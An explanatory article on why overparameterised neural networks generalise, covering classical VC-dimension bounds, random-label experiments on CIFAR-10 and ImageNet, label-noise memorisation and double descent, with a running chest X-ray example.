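# Why overparameterised deep networks generalise, and why training-set size alone does not predict overfitting

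## Parameters, training data and the classical expectation of overfitting

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, and training changes them until the predictions match a set of examples, called the training set. Deep networks have thousands to billions of parameters, often far more than the number of training examples. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training set perfectly.

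Statisticians have long distrusted overparameterised models. A method flexible enough to fit its training data exactly can also fit chance patterns in that data, and so should do badly on new data. Yet deep networks usually do well on new data, which is called generalisation. Why overparameterised networks generalise is a central question in machine learning theory. The question matters in practice in medical imaging, where datasets are small, errors have serious consequences, and researchers often judge the risk of a bad model by the number of training images.

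### Learning from labelled X-rays

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 chest X-rays, and a radiologist has marked each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Supervised learning uses labelled examples like these to build a model, which is a rule for labelling new images. The model's input is the brightness of each pixel, and its output is a number between 0 and 1, which the hospital reads as the probability of pneumonia. In a neural network, the arrangement of layers determines the form of the calculation, and the parameters determine the rest. Every setting of the parameters gives a different model, so a single arrangement of layers defines a huge class of possible models.

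Training starts from random parameters. A loss function scores each prediction against the radiologist's label. A common one is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent then calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Ma and Ng (2026), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, write the step as θ ← θ − α × (slope of the loss), where θ is a parameter and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, a variant called stochastic gradient descent, and training passes through the whole collection many times.

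The model's training error is the share of the 50,000 training images it gets wrong after training. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among new X-rays from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. The classical theory assumes that training and test images are drawn independently from a single population, an assumption that fails if a hospital changes its scanners or its patient mix.

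People use "overfitting" in two ways. Ma and Ng apply it to a model with a small training error and a large test error, and so a large gap between the two. In the comparative sense, a model overfits when it fits the training set so closely that it predicts new cases worse than a looser fit would have. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose network A misreads none of its training X-rays and 8% of new ones, while network B misreads 9% and 10%. Network A has the larger gap, but a clinic should still prefer it because it misreads fewer new X-rays. It has overfitted in the comparative sense only if a looser fit would have misread fewer than 8% of new ones.

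Noisy labels make the gap between training and test error even less reliable as a sign of harm. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that if a fraction q of labels is unpredictably wrong, even the best possible model disagrees with new labels at rate q. A model that fits every training label has zero training error, so its gap is at least q, however large the training set. With 10% noise, the gap is at least ten percentage points, even if no model could do better on new data. They call a perfect fit that does no harm "benign interpolation" rather than the popular "benign overfitting", because "overfitting" already implies harm.

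### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Curve fitting illustrates why a model that fits its training data closely is classically expected to do worse on new data. Ma and Ng generate points from a quadratic curve, add random noise, and fit polynomials of different degrees. A straight line misses the bend, and would miss it even with infinitely many points. They call this kind of error bias. A fifth-degree polynomial passes through every training point but predicts new ones badly. When they refit it to other small samples from the same source, the curves differ visibly because each follows the noise in its own sample. Variance measures this instability. The quadratic predicts new points better than the straight line or the fifth-degree polynomial.

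When a model predicts a number, its expected squared error on a new case is exactly the sum of noise that no model can remove, the square of the bias, and the variance. Ma and Ng note that researchers have not agreed on the right decomposition for classification, which is what the X-ray model does, so this decomposition applies there only as an analogy.

In the classical picture, a model's bias falls and its variance rises as it becomes more complex, so test error plotted against complexity forms a U. Models on the left of the U underfit and models on the right overfit, with what Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call the "sweet spot" between them. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, compares overfitting to a botanist with a photographic memory, who decides that a new tree is not a tree because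 its leaf count matches none she has seen, and underfitting to her lazy brother, who calls anything green a tree. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a standard textbook as saying that a model that makes no mistakes in training "is overfit to the training data" and should usually be expected to do badly on new cases.

### Capacity and the counting bound

The horizontal axis of the U-shaped curve needs a measure of complexity. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, uses capacity, which is how many different labellings a class of models can fit. Ten X-rays have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible labellings into two groups. If every one of these labellings is produced by some model in the class, the class "shatters" those ten images. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the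 largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines dividing a flat sheet in two can shatter three well-placed points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3.

Capacity matters because training chooses a model after seeing the data. If the hospital fixed one model in advance and ran it on the 50,000 images, the resulting error rate would lie within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% probability. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the best performer chosen from a large class, which may have done well by chance. Similarly, if you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, there is about a 62% chance that at least one lands heads every time. Uniform convergence rules out such flukes. It means that, with high probability, training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once, including whichever one training picks. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain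 the central theorem of the field, which states that a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as capacity gets smaller.

For a class with a finite number of models the proof takes two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one fixed model's training error is off by more than γ to 2e<sup>−2γ²n</sup>, where n is the number of training examples. With |H| models in the class, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most |H| times larger. Set this chance equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for γ:

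$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this logarithm as the penalty for searching over the class, and the penalty is small for moderate classes.

The bound is too loose to be useful for a neural network. Parameters are real numbers in theory, which would make the class infinite, but a computer stores each in a fixed number of bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) uses this fact to treat all trained networks as members of a finite class. For a network with one million 32-bit parameters, which is small by current standards, |H| is 2<sup>32,000,000</sup>, and its natural logarithm is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 X-rays and δ = 0.05, the second logarithm adds 3.7. Dividing the sum by 2n = 100,000 gives about 222, and the square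 root of that is 14.9.

So test error exceeds training error by at most 1,490 percentage points. This bound is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Storing the parameters at lower precision does not help much, since even at one bit per parameter the bound is 260 percentage points. To bring the bound down to five percentage points at the original precision, the hospital would need about 4.4 billion X-rays or a model with eleven parameters.

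Ma and Ng make the same argument with 64-bit numbers, but warn that it is not the "right" one because it depends on how computers store numbers. They still think it is roughly correct to conclude that, for methods that minimise training error, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Rules of thumb such as ten examples per parameter use the same proportional relationship.

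The bound remains uninformative when the VC dimension replaces the bit count. Upper bounds on a network's VC dimension grow roughly in line with the parameter count and with the square of the number of layers, according to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the parameter count, so a bound based on it needs as many examples as parameters before it drops below 1. Burges plots one version for 10,000 examples, in which the capacity term exceeds 1 once the VC dimension is more than 37% of the sample size, or 3,700. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also lists more refined classical bounds, based on the size of the weights or on how far examples lie from the decision boundary, as vacuous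 at the network sizes common in image recognition.

A model with a vacuous bound may still generalise well, as Sterkenburg and colleagues are careful to note. The guarantee requires low capacity because it has to hold for every possible relation between images and labels, including unnatural ones. A model class whose capacity is too high for the guarantee may still work well on the relations that occur in actual chest X-rays. In 1998 Burges gave the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each new case the label of the most similar training case. It fits any training set perfectly, provided no two identical cases carry different labels. Its VC dimension is infinite, yet it can still perform well.

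### One parameter, infinite capacity

The counting argument also wrongly assumes that the number of parameters measures capacity. One class of models labels a number x "+" when sin(ax) is above zero and "−" otherwise, where the parameter a sets how fast the wave oscillates. Burges, who credits the example to E. Levin and J. S. Denker, shows that this class has infinite VC dimension despite having only one parameter.

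The construction puts the points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and allows any choice of labels. The parameter a is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point is "−", 100 if the second is, and 1,000 if the third is. For the labels −, +, −, this makes a = 1011π. At x = 0.1, ax is 101.1π, which leaves 1.1π after removing whole multiples of 2π, so the sine is negative. At x = 0.01, ax is 10.11π, which leaves 0.11π, so the sine is positive. At x = 0.001, ax is 1.011π and the sine is negative again, so all three labels are correct. This works because the digits of a/π record the labels, and multiplying by x moves the digit for that point into the units place, where a 1 flips the sign. LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the proof for any number of points.

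The class cannot shatter every set: no value of a gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels +, +, −, +. The trick also needs a parameter of unlimited precision. If a were stored in 32 bits, it could take only 2<sup>32</sup> values, so the VC dimension could be at most 32. Even so, a parameter count omits two essential things: how much each parameter can encode and how the model uses it. Straight-line classifiers probably encouraged people to confuse parameter count with capacity, because in k dimensions their VC dimension is k + 1, almost exactly their number of parameters. A lecturer at the University of Toronto calls the match "just a coincidence" on a slide.

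Parameter count can also overstate a model's tendency to overfit. Ma and Ng replace each coefficient of a linear classifier with u² − v², which doubles the number of parameters without changing the class of models. Wilson fits a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, so the fit uses high-degree terms only where they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems, this polynomial did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial at every sample size tried. The penalised and unpenalised versions both have sixteen parameters.

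### The puzzle

Classical theory offers a generalisation guarantee to learners that keep capacity low or give up some training accuracy for simplicity. Overparameterised networks can predict well without doing either, even when they fit their training data perfectly. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that the same networks also fit completely random labels, so training is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of the function class. This leaves two questions. The first is why training settles on a good fit when the class contains countless bad ones. The second is whether the size of the generalisation gap can be predicted in advance from the number of images, the number of parameters or some property of the trained network. Answering the first would not automatically answer the second.

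Researchers disagree about how well existing theory explains why overparameterised networks generalise. Wilson thinks decades-old frameworks largely explain it. These frameworks weight models by how plausible they were before training instead of counting them, and some give non-vacuous generalisation bounds for large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues think a gap remains, because they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. The theory is more discouraging about predicting how well a network will generalise. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves limits on how tight any generalisation bound can be for overparameterised models, whatever their architecture, even when the bound takes the training algorithm into account.

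## Experiments with random labels

To test how much sample size explains by itself, researchers can keep it fixed and remove everything there is to learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by giving every training image a random label, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The images, network and training procedure stayed the same. Because the random labels had nothing to do with the images, no model could predict the labels of new images better than by guessing.

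### Fitting labels that carry no information

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images, as many as the hospital's X-rays in the earlier example, and 10,000 test images. Two of the network designs were smaller versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. The others were plain networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The networks had 24 to 35 parameters per training image. Training used the same settings for true and random labels, with no regularisers, which are techniques for discouraging overfitting.

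The table gives the percentage of images that each network labelled correctly. Guessing gets 10%.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
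| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks in the second row were trained without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. With or without it, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and none did meaningfully better than guessing on test images.

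Networks in these experiments needed only about three times as many epochs, or passes through the training set, to fit random labels as to fit true ones, according to Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured the slowdown in other convolutional networks. Their fitted curves imply about 12 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels and about 36 on random ones.

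Zhang and colleagues also randomised the images instead of the labels. In one version they scrambled the pixels of each image in a different order, and in another they replaced the pixels with random noise. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and began fitting it sooner than with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart because they lie further apart than photographs of similar objects. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every training label. As the share of random labels increased, test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of guessing.

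The larger test used a full-sized network, Inception V3, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. After training on random labels, the network's top choice matched the label for 95.20% of the training images and 0.11% of the test images. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any training settings for the random labels, and thought that doing so might have produced a perfect fit.

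A network doesn't need to be unusually large to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any labels to n distinct images of d numbers each. Their 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images had 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights would be enough, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. In the construction, every hidden unit projects the images onto the same line and switches on at its own threshold, just before one of the images. The first image therefore activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one at a time to give each image its label. The theorem shows only that such weights exist, but in the experiments ordinary training also found weights that fit random labels.

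### Training without regularisers

If the networks can memorise noise, regularisers might be what stops them from overfitting real data. Zhang and colleagues switched three common ones on and off. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step.

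On CIFAR-10 with true labels, the small Inception network got 89.05% of test images right with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. Cropping accounted for almost all of the difference, because weight decay changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points in either direction. AlexNet fell from 81.22% to 76.07%. The effect was much larger on ImageNet:

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
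|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It is unnecessary in the sense that a network trained on ImageNet without it reached 59.80% test accuracy, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. But removing the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 points and widened the generalisation gap from 14 points to 40. It is insufficient because networks with weight decay and dropout still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random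 labels on CIFAR-10 at all.

On CIFAR-10, architecture affected generalisation more than any regulariser did. Without regularisers, the small Inception network and a plain network with three hidden layers both fitted all 50,000 true labels, and their parameter counts differ by only 5%. The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points for Inception and 48 for the plain network. A plain network with one hidden layer has 27% fewer parameters than Inception, and its gap was 49 points. So the ratio of images to parameters was a poor guide to the gap, even with true labels.

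### The argument from identical sample size

The random-label experiment leads to a stronger conclusion, in four steps:

1. Train the small Inception network on the true CIFAR-10 labels without regularisers. It gets 100% of training images and 85.75% of test images right, a gap of 14 points.
2. Train it again, in the same way and on the same 50,000 images, with random labels. It gets 100% and 9.78% right, a gap of 90 points.
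3. The number of images, the number of parameters, the architecture and the optimiser are identical in the two runs. Any formula that uses only these quantities gives the same answer for both.
4. No single answer fits both gaps. A prediction must miss at least one of them by about 38 points. An upper bound that holds in both cases must be at least 90 points, which is almost useless for the true labels.

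A rule such as "ten examples per parameter" is a formula of this type, and so is any minimum number of images meant to apply to all tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the argument in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* to test proposed measures of generalisation. They reason that a measure cannot be good if it has the same value for natural and randomised data.

Several classical quantities cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones. The VC dimension depends only on the class of models. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, a class of models can match random ±1 labels on a given set of images, so it is close to its maximum for networks that can match any labels. Uniform stability limits how much a trained model's loss can change when one training example is swapped for another, but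 it is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the classical account can't be defended by arguing that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, so that the network's effective capacity is low. If that part were simple, uniform convergence would hold for it, and training error would be close to true error. Random labels make the true error high, but the training error was close to zero.

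Sample size can still matter. Real datasets are not random, and within one task, more examples from the same source may well shrink the gap between training and test error. A hospital that doubles its collection of carefully labelled X-rays can reasonably hope for a better model, but doubling would gain it nothing if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. The number of examples therefore helps predict overfitting only when combined with knowledge of the task and the labels. The random-label argument doesn't rule out measures that take account of the labels or the trained network, and it doesn't explain why training on true labels leads to a good solution.

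### Kernel machines and Gaussian processes

Kernel machines behave this way too. A kernel machine labels a new image by adding up a contribution from each training image, weighted by a similarity formula called the kernel. Zhang and colleagues set the contributions so that the machine fitted every training label exactly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its test error was only 1.2%, and adding a regulariser did not help. On CIFAR-10, test error was 46% when the kernel compared raw pixels and 17% when the images first passed through an untrained convolutional network. Both versions fitted the same 50,000 labels exactly, so the difference came from the measure of similarity.

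Belkin and colleagues ran the random-label test on two kernels. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the Laplacian kernel took 8 epochs to fit the true labels and 21 to fit random ones. The smoother Gaussian kernel took 46 epochs for the true labels and 1,066 for the random ones. The two kernels did about equally well on test data, so how easily a method fits random labels is a poor guide to how well it predicts when the labels are real. With 80% of the MNIST labels corrupted, kernel machines of both types that fitted every label still predicted well above chance.

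Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, repeated the test with a Gaussian process. This model starts from a probability distribution over functions, here one that favours smooth functions, and updates it with the training data. On random CIFAR-10 labels, its training accuracy was 100% and its test accuracy 10.4%. On the true labels, it reached 72.8% in training and 54.3% in testing. The parallel with deep networks is therefore imperfect, because the model did not fit all the true labels. *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports a closer match, a Gaussian process derived from convolutional networks that fitted every true training label and still classified 67% of test images correctly.

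Wilson and Izmailov also calculated the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels before training on them. It fell as they randomised more of the labels, both for a Gaussian process and for a neural network. Unlike a parameter count, it can therefore be used to distinguish real labels from random ones.

The main objection to Zhang and colleagues rests on these replications. Their paper won a best-paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2017, and *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the 2021 version, says its title question has come to drive deep learning theory. Wilson objects that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He argues that a flexible model with a preference for simple solutions will fit noise when the data require it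 and still predict well on structured data. He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail the randomisation test, but the older guarantees he favours pass it. The two sides disagree about how surprising the result is, but neither defends parameter count as a predictor of generalisation.

### What networks learn first

Later experiments found differences between learning and memorising that do not show up in the final training accuracy. For *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. The network was evidently using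 patterns that real examples share. Arpit and colleagues also found that well-tuned dropout could make it harder for networks to fit noise without harming performance on real data, which qualifies the earlier finding that regularisers do little to prevent memorisation.

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) found that networks could fit significantly fewer examples with random labels than with the original ones. In experiments for *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the networks' inner layers had low rank after training on true labels, meaning that they relied on few independent directions, and much higher rank after training on random labels.

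Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starts on the same random labels. The networks gave the same answers on the training images but different answers on new ones, and their confidence in these conflicting answers grew during training. Networks trained on true labels gave largely the same answers on new images as well. Comparing the answers of separately trained networks on new images can therefore show whether the training labels were true or random, without any labels for the new images.

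When a dataset mixes right and wrong labels, networks often learn the right ones first. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports this pattern in plain networks with 20% to 80% of the training labels corrupted. After five epochs, the networks predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled examples at 20% corruption and 83% at 80% corruption, and they had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. Test accuracy had already peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and fell as memorisation progressed.

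This suggests stopping early when some labels are probably wrong, as they are in most medical datasets. But early stopping is not always best. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained networks on 7,000 pictures of cats and dogs, a fifth of them with random labels. The larger and deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after memorising all the random labels.

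Networks can also fit wrong labels before right ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports this order in networks learning arithmetic and a similar order in a small network trained on MNIST. Both experiments used the whole training set for every update instead of small random batches. The proposed explanation is that wrong labels can then produce a stronger training signal per example than right ones. Which labels a network learns first therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on the data.

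## Experiments that vary model size, training time and sample count

Some experiments keep the task fixed and vary the size of the network, the length of training or the number of examples. In many of them, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows, whereas the classical account predicts only a fall and then a rise. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this shape "double descent". The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just fit the whole training set.

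### A peak at about 50 hidden units

Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits and varied the number of hidden units, H. Each image has 784 pixels, so each hidden unit has 784 weights plus a constant. Each of the ten outputs, one per digit, has H weights plus a constant. The network therefore has 785H + 10(H + 1) = 795H + 10 parameters.

The threshold depends on how many numbers the network has to match. The training loss was the squared difference between the ten outputs and ten targets, which were 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, so the 4,000 images supply 40,000 targets. Solving a system of linear equations exactly generally requires as many unknowns as equations, which suggests a threshold near 40,000 parameters. A network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 parameters, which is 39,760 for 50 hidden units and 40,555 for 51.

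As network size increased, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve up to a peak, then fell again. Across the experiments, which also covered other kinds of model, the best model beyond the peak usually had lower test error than the best one before it.

Belkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier researchers may have missed the peak. It is narrow, so researchers who try only a few model sizes can skip it and conclude that bigger is simply better. Practitioners also tend to stop training when error on held-out data stops improving, whereas Belkin and colleagues trained theirs for up to 6,000 epochs. Small networks are also hard to train. To get steady results below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. With random starts throughout, the results varied more but the peak was still visible.

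The equation-counting rule worked for this network, but it does not hold in general. Belkin and colleagues extended it to ImageNet, where about a million images and a thousand classes imply a threshold of about a billion parameters. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3, which has roughly 24 million parameters, to fit 95% of random ImageNet labels. A network classifies an image correctly if its largest output is the one for the right class, which is a weaker requirement than matching a thousand targets exactly.

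### Wider networks and longer training

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same shape in modern architectures. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs each, changing only the number of filters in each layer. Before training, they gave each label a 15% chance of being replaced by a random wrong one. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak at about the width where training error approached zero, and fell again.

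Corrupting more labels, using data augmentation and adding more examples each made the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. This is good evidence that the peak occurs at the threshold rather than at a particular network size. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also showed a peak when trained without corrupted labels to translate German into English and English into French.

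Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that test error peaks at the threshold because effectively only one solution fits the training data there, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A larger network has many exact fits, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage to its other predictions. Mathematicians have worked out this explanation in detail for linear models, but it remains a conjecture for deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues support it with an experiment in which they trained groups of five networks, each with its own random draw of wrong labels, and combined their predictions by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold, as expected if the errors there come from instability that differs from one network to the next.

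Test error can follow the same shape as training time increases. With 20% label noise, the test error of small ResNets fell throughout training. In medium-sized networks, which could barely fit the training set by the end, it fell and then rose. In large networks, it fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. In some runs with 10% noise, the final test error was lower than the first minimum. A researcher who stops training at the first rise can therefore miss a better model, much as in the cat-and-dog experiments with noisy labels.

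### When more data makes test error worse

Adding training examples generally lowers the curve of test error against model size. It also moves the peak to the right, because fitting more examples takes a larger model.

These effects can conflict, as the MNIST example shows. With 4,000 images, the threshold is at about 50 hidden units. With 18,000 images there are 180,000 targets, and the threshold moves to about 226 units. A network with 226 hidden units is well past the peak when it trains on 4,000 images and at the peak when it trains on 18,000. Whether its test error rises with the larger training set depends on which effect is larger.

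For some transformers, the shift was larger. Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 samples of German–English translation, without added noise. They measured test loss by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next word. With more data, the small and large transformers did better, but some mid-sized ones did worse.

Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed a milder version. Over a range of model sizes, doubling the training set did not improve test error, nor did quadrupling it in another comparison. More data helped outside that range. Researchers have since looked for both effects in medical images, including chest radiographs.

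Nakkiran and colleagues never saw more data hurt performance when they stopped each network at its best point in training, though they knew of no reason why it could not. The finding that more data can hurt is therefore not a reason to collect fewer images, but a fixed model trained to completion on a larger dataset may perform no better, or even worse, unless the model or the training also changes.

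### Effective model complexity

To describe all three sweeps with one quantity, Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity. It is the largest number of samples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no training error:

$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ samples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

The average is over random training sets of size n, and ε is a small tolerance, which they set at 0.1. A "training procedure" includes the architecture, the optimiser, the number of epochs and any regularisers. The hospital could estimate this quantity by training the same network from scratch on 1,000 X-rays, then 2,000, then 4,000, until the network could no longer fit them all.

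Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis compares effective model complexity with the actual sample count, n. When complexity is far below or far above n, any change that raises it should lower test error. When the two are close, raising complexity may lower or raise test error. They call the hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to choose ε and cannot say in advance how wide the critical zone is. This makes it hard to refute, because almost any rise in test error near the threshold is consistent with it.

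Effective model complexity depends on the labels and the training as well as the network. Longer training raises it, and corrupted labels lower it because they are harder to fit. Two hospitals could train the same network on the same number of X-rays, and one could be at the peak in test error while the other was well past it, because one had more labelling errors or trained for longer. The number of images, its ratio to the parameter count and the VC dimension would be the same for both, so they can't explain the difference.

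*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* measures how many examples a network can fit. The experimenters trained each network on ever larger samples until it failed to fit one perfectly, and checked that every run had reached a true minimum of the loss, to rule out short training as the cause of a failure. Networks often fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, but convolutional networks trained on real labels could fit more images than they had parameters, which plain networks could not. Among the image datasets, networks fitted the most examples from MNIST and the fewest from ImageNet. Increasing the number of classes made real labels harder to fit and random ones easier. Training with small random batches let networks fit more examples than full-batch training did.

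Estimates of how many bits a model can store per parameter also vary. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and finds that double descent begins when the training data contain more bits than the model can hold. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a related method on small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. The dataset size at which double descent begins could therefore differ more than fourfold between two models with equal parameter counts.

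### When the peak shrinks or disappears

The largest peaks come from experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, ResNet18s showed a plateau near the threshold, which grew into a peak only as Nakkiran and colleagues added noise. OpenAI, where one of them worked, describes the peak without label noise as "smaller and easy to miss" in its summary of the research. A peak did appear with clean labels on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and in the translation experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues think noise is only a way of making the task harder, and that the important factor is a mismatch between the data and the functions the network can easily represent.

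Early stopping usually removes the peak in test error, which fits the hypothesis, since a network that stops early never reaches near-zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where the peak remained even when they stopped each network at its best epoch. Belkin and colleagues note that regularisation can also hide the peak, by preventing an exact fit or lowering the model's effective capacity. But the regularisation has to be strong enough, and in one experiment with noisy labels, convolutional networks trained with weight decay still showed double descent. Test error also showed double descent when Nakkiran and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay instead of the network's size.

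The peak also depends on the method used to make predictions from the training data. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compared ordinary training with an approximate Bayesian method, which averages the predictions of many plausible parameter settings. Ordinary training produced a sharp peak, while averaging produced no pronounced one. With purely random labels, the ordinary network's test loss at the peak was about four times that of the averaged predictions, which stayed close to the loss from guessing. Much of the increase in test loss therefore seems to come from relying on a single exact fit. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) attributes the presence and shape of double descent in models that predict survival times to the loss function as well as to model capacity.

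These objections make the peak less important in practice, because most careful practitioners stop early or regularise. But they do not rescue the classical U-shaped curve of test error against model size. Even without a peak, large networks that fit their training data perfectly often do better than small ones that do not.

### Does the second descent come from the way people count parameters?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that double descent in models other than deep networks comes from what researchers plot on the horizontal axis. They reanalysed three examples from Belkin and colleagues: decision trees, boosting and linear regression.

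A decision tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and predicts the average label in each. Belkin and colleagues first made one tree larger by adding leaves. Once it fitted the 10,000 training images, they could add parameters only by adding more trees and averaging their predictions. Their plot of error against parameter count therefore combines two kinds of growth, and the second descent starts exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. When Curth and colleagues varied each kind separately, neither produced a double descent. Error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as leaves increased, and it only fell as trees increased. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same pattern with boosting, which builds trees in sequence to correct earlier errors.

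Curth and colleagues found a hidden switch in linear regression, where only the number of input features grows. Once the features outnumber the n training examples, the usual method of choosing among exact fits is equivalent to fitting only n coefficients, and extra features only improve the n combinations of inputs that those coefficients weight. The researchers could again move the peak in test error, and could even create several peaks.

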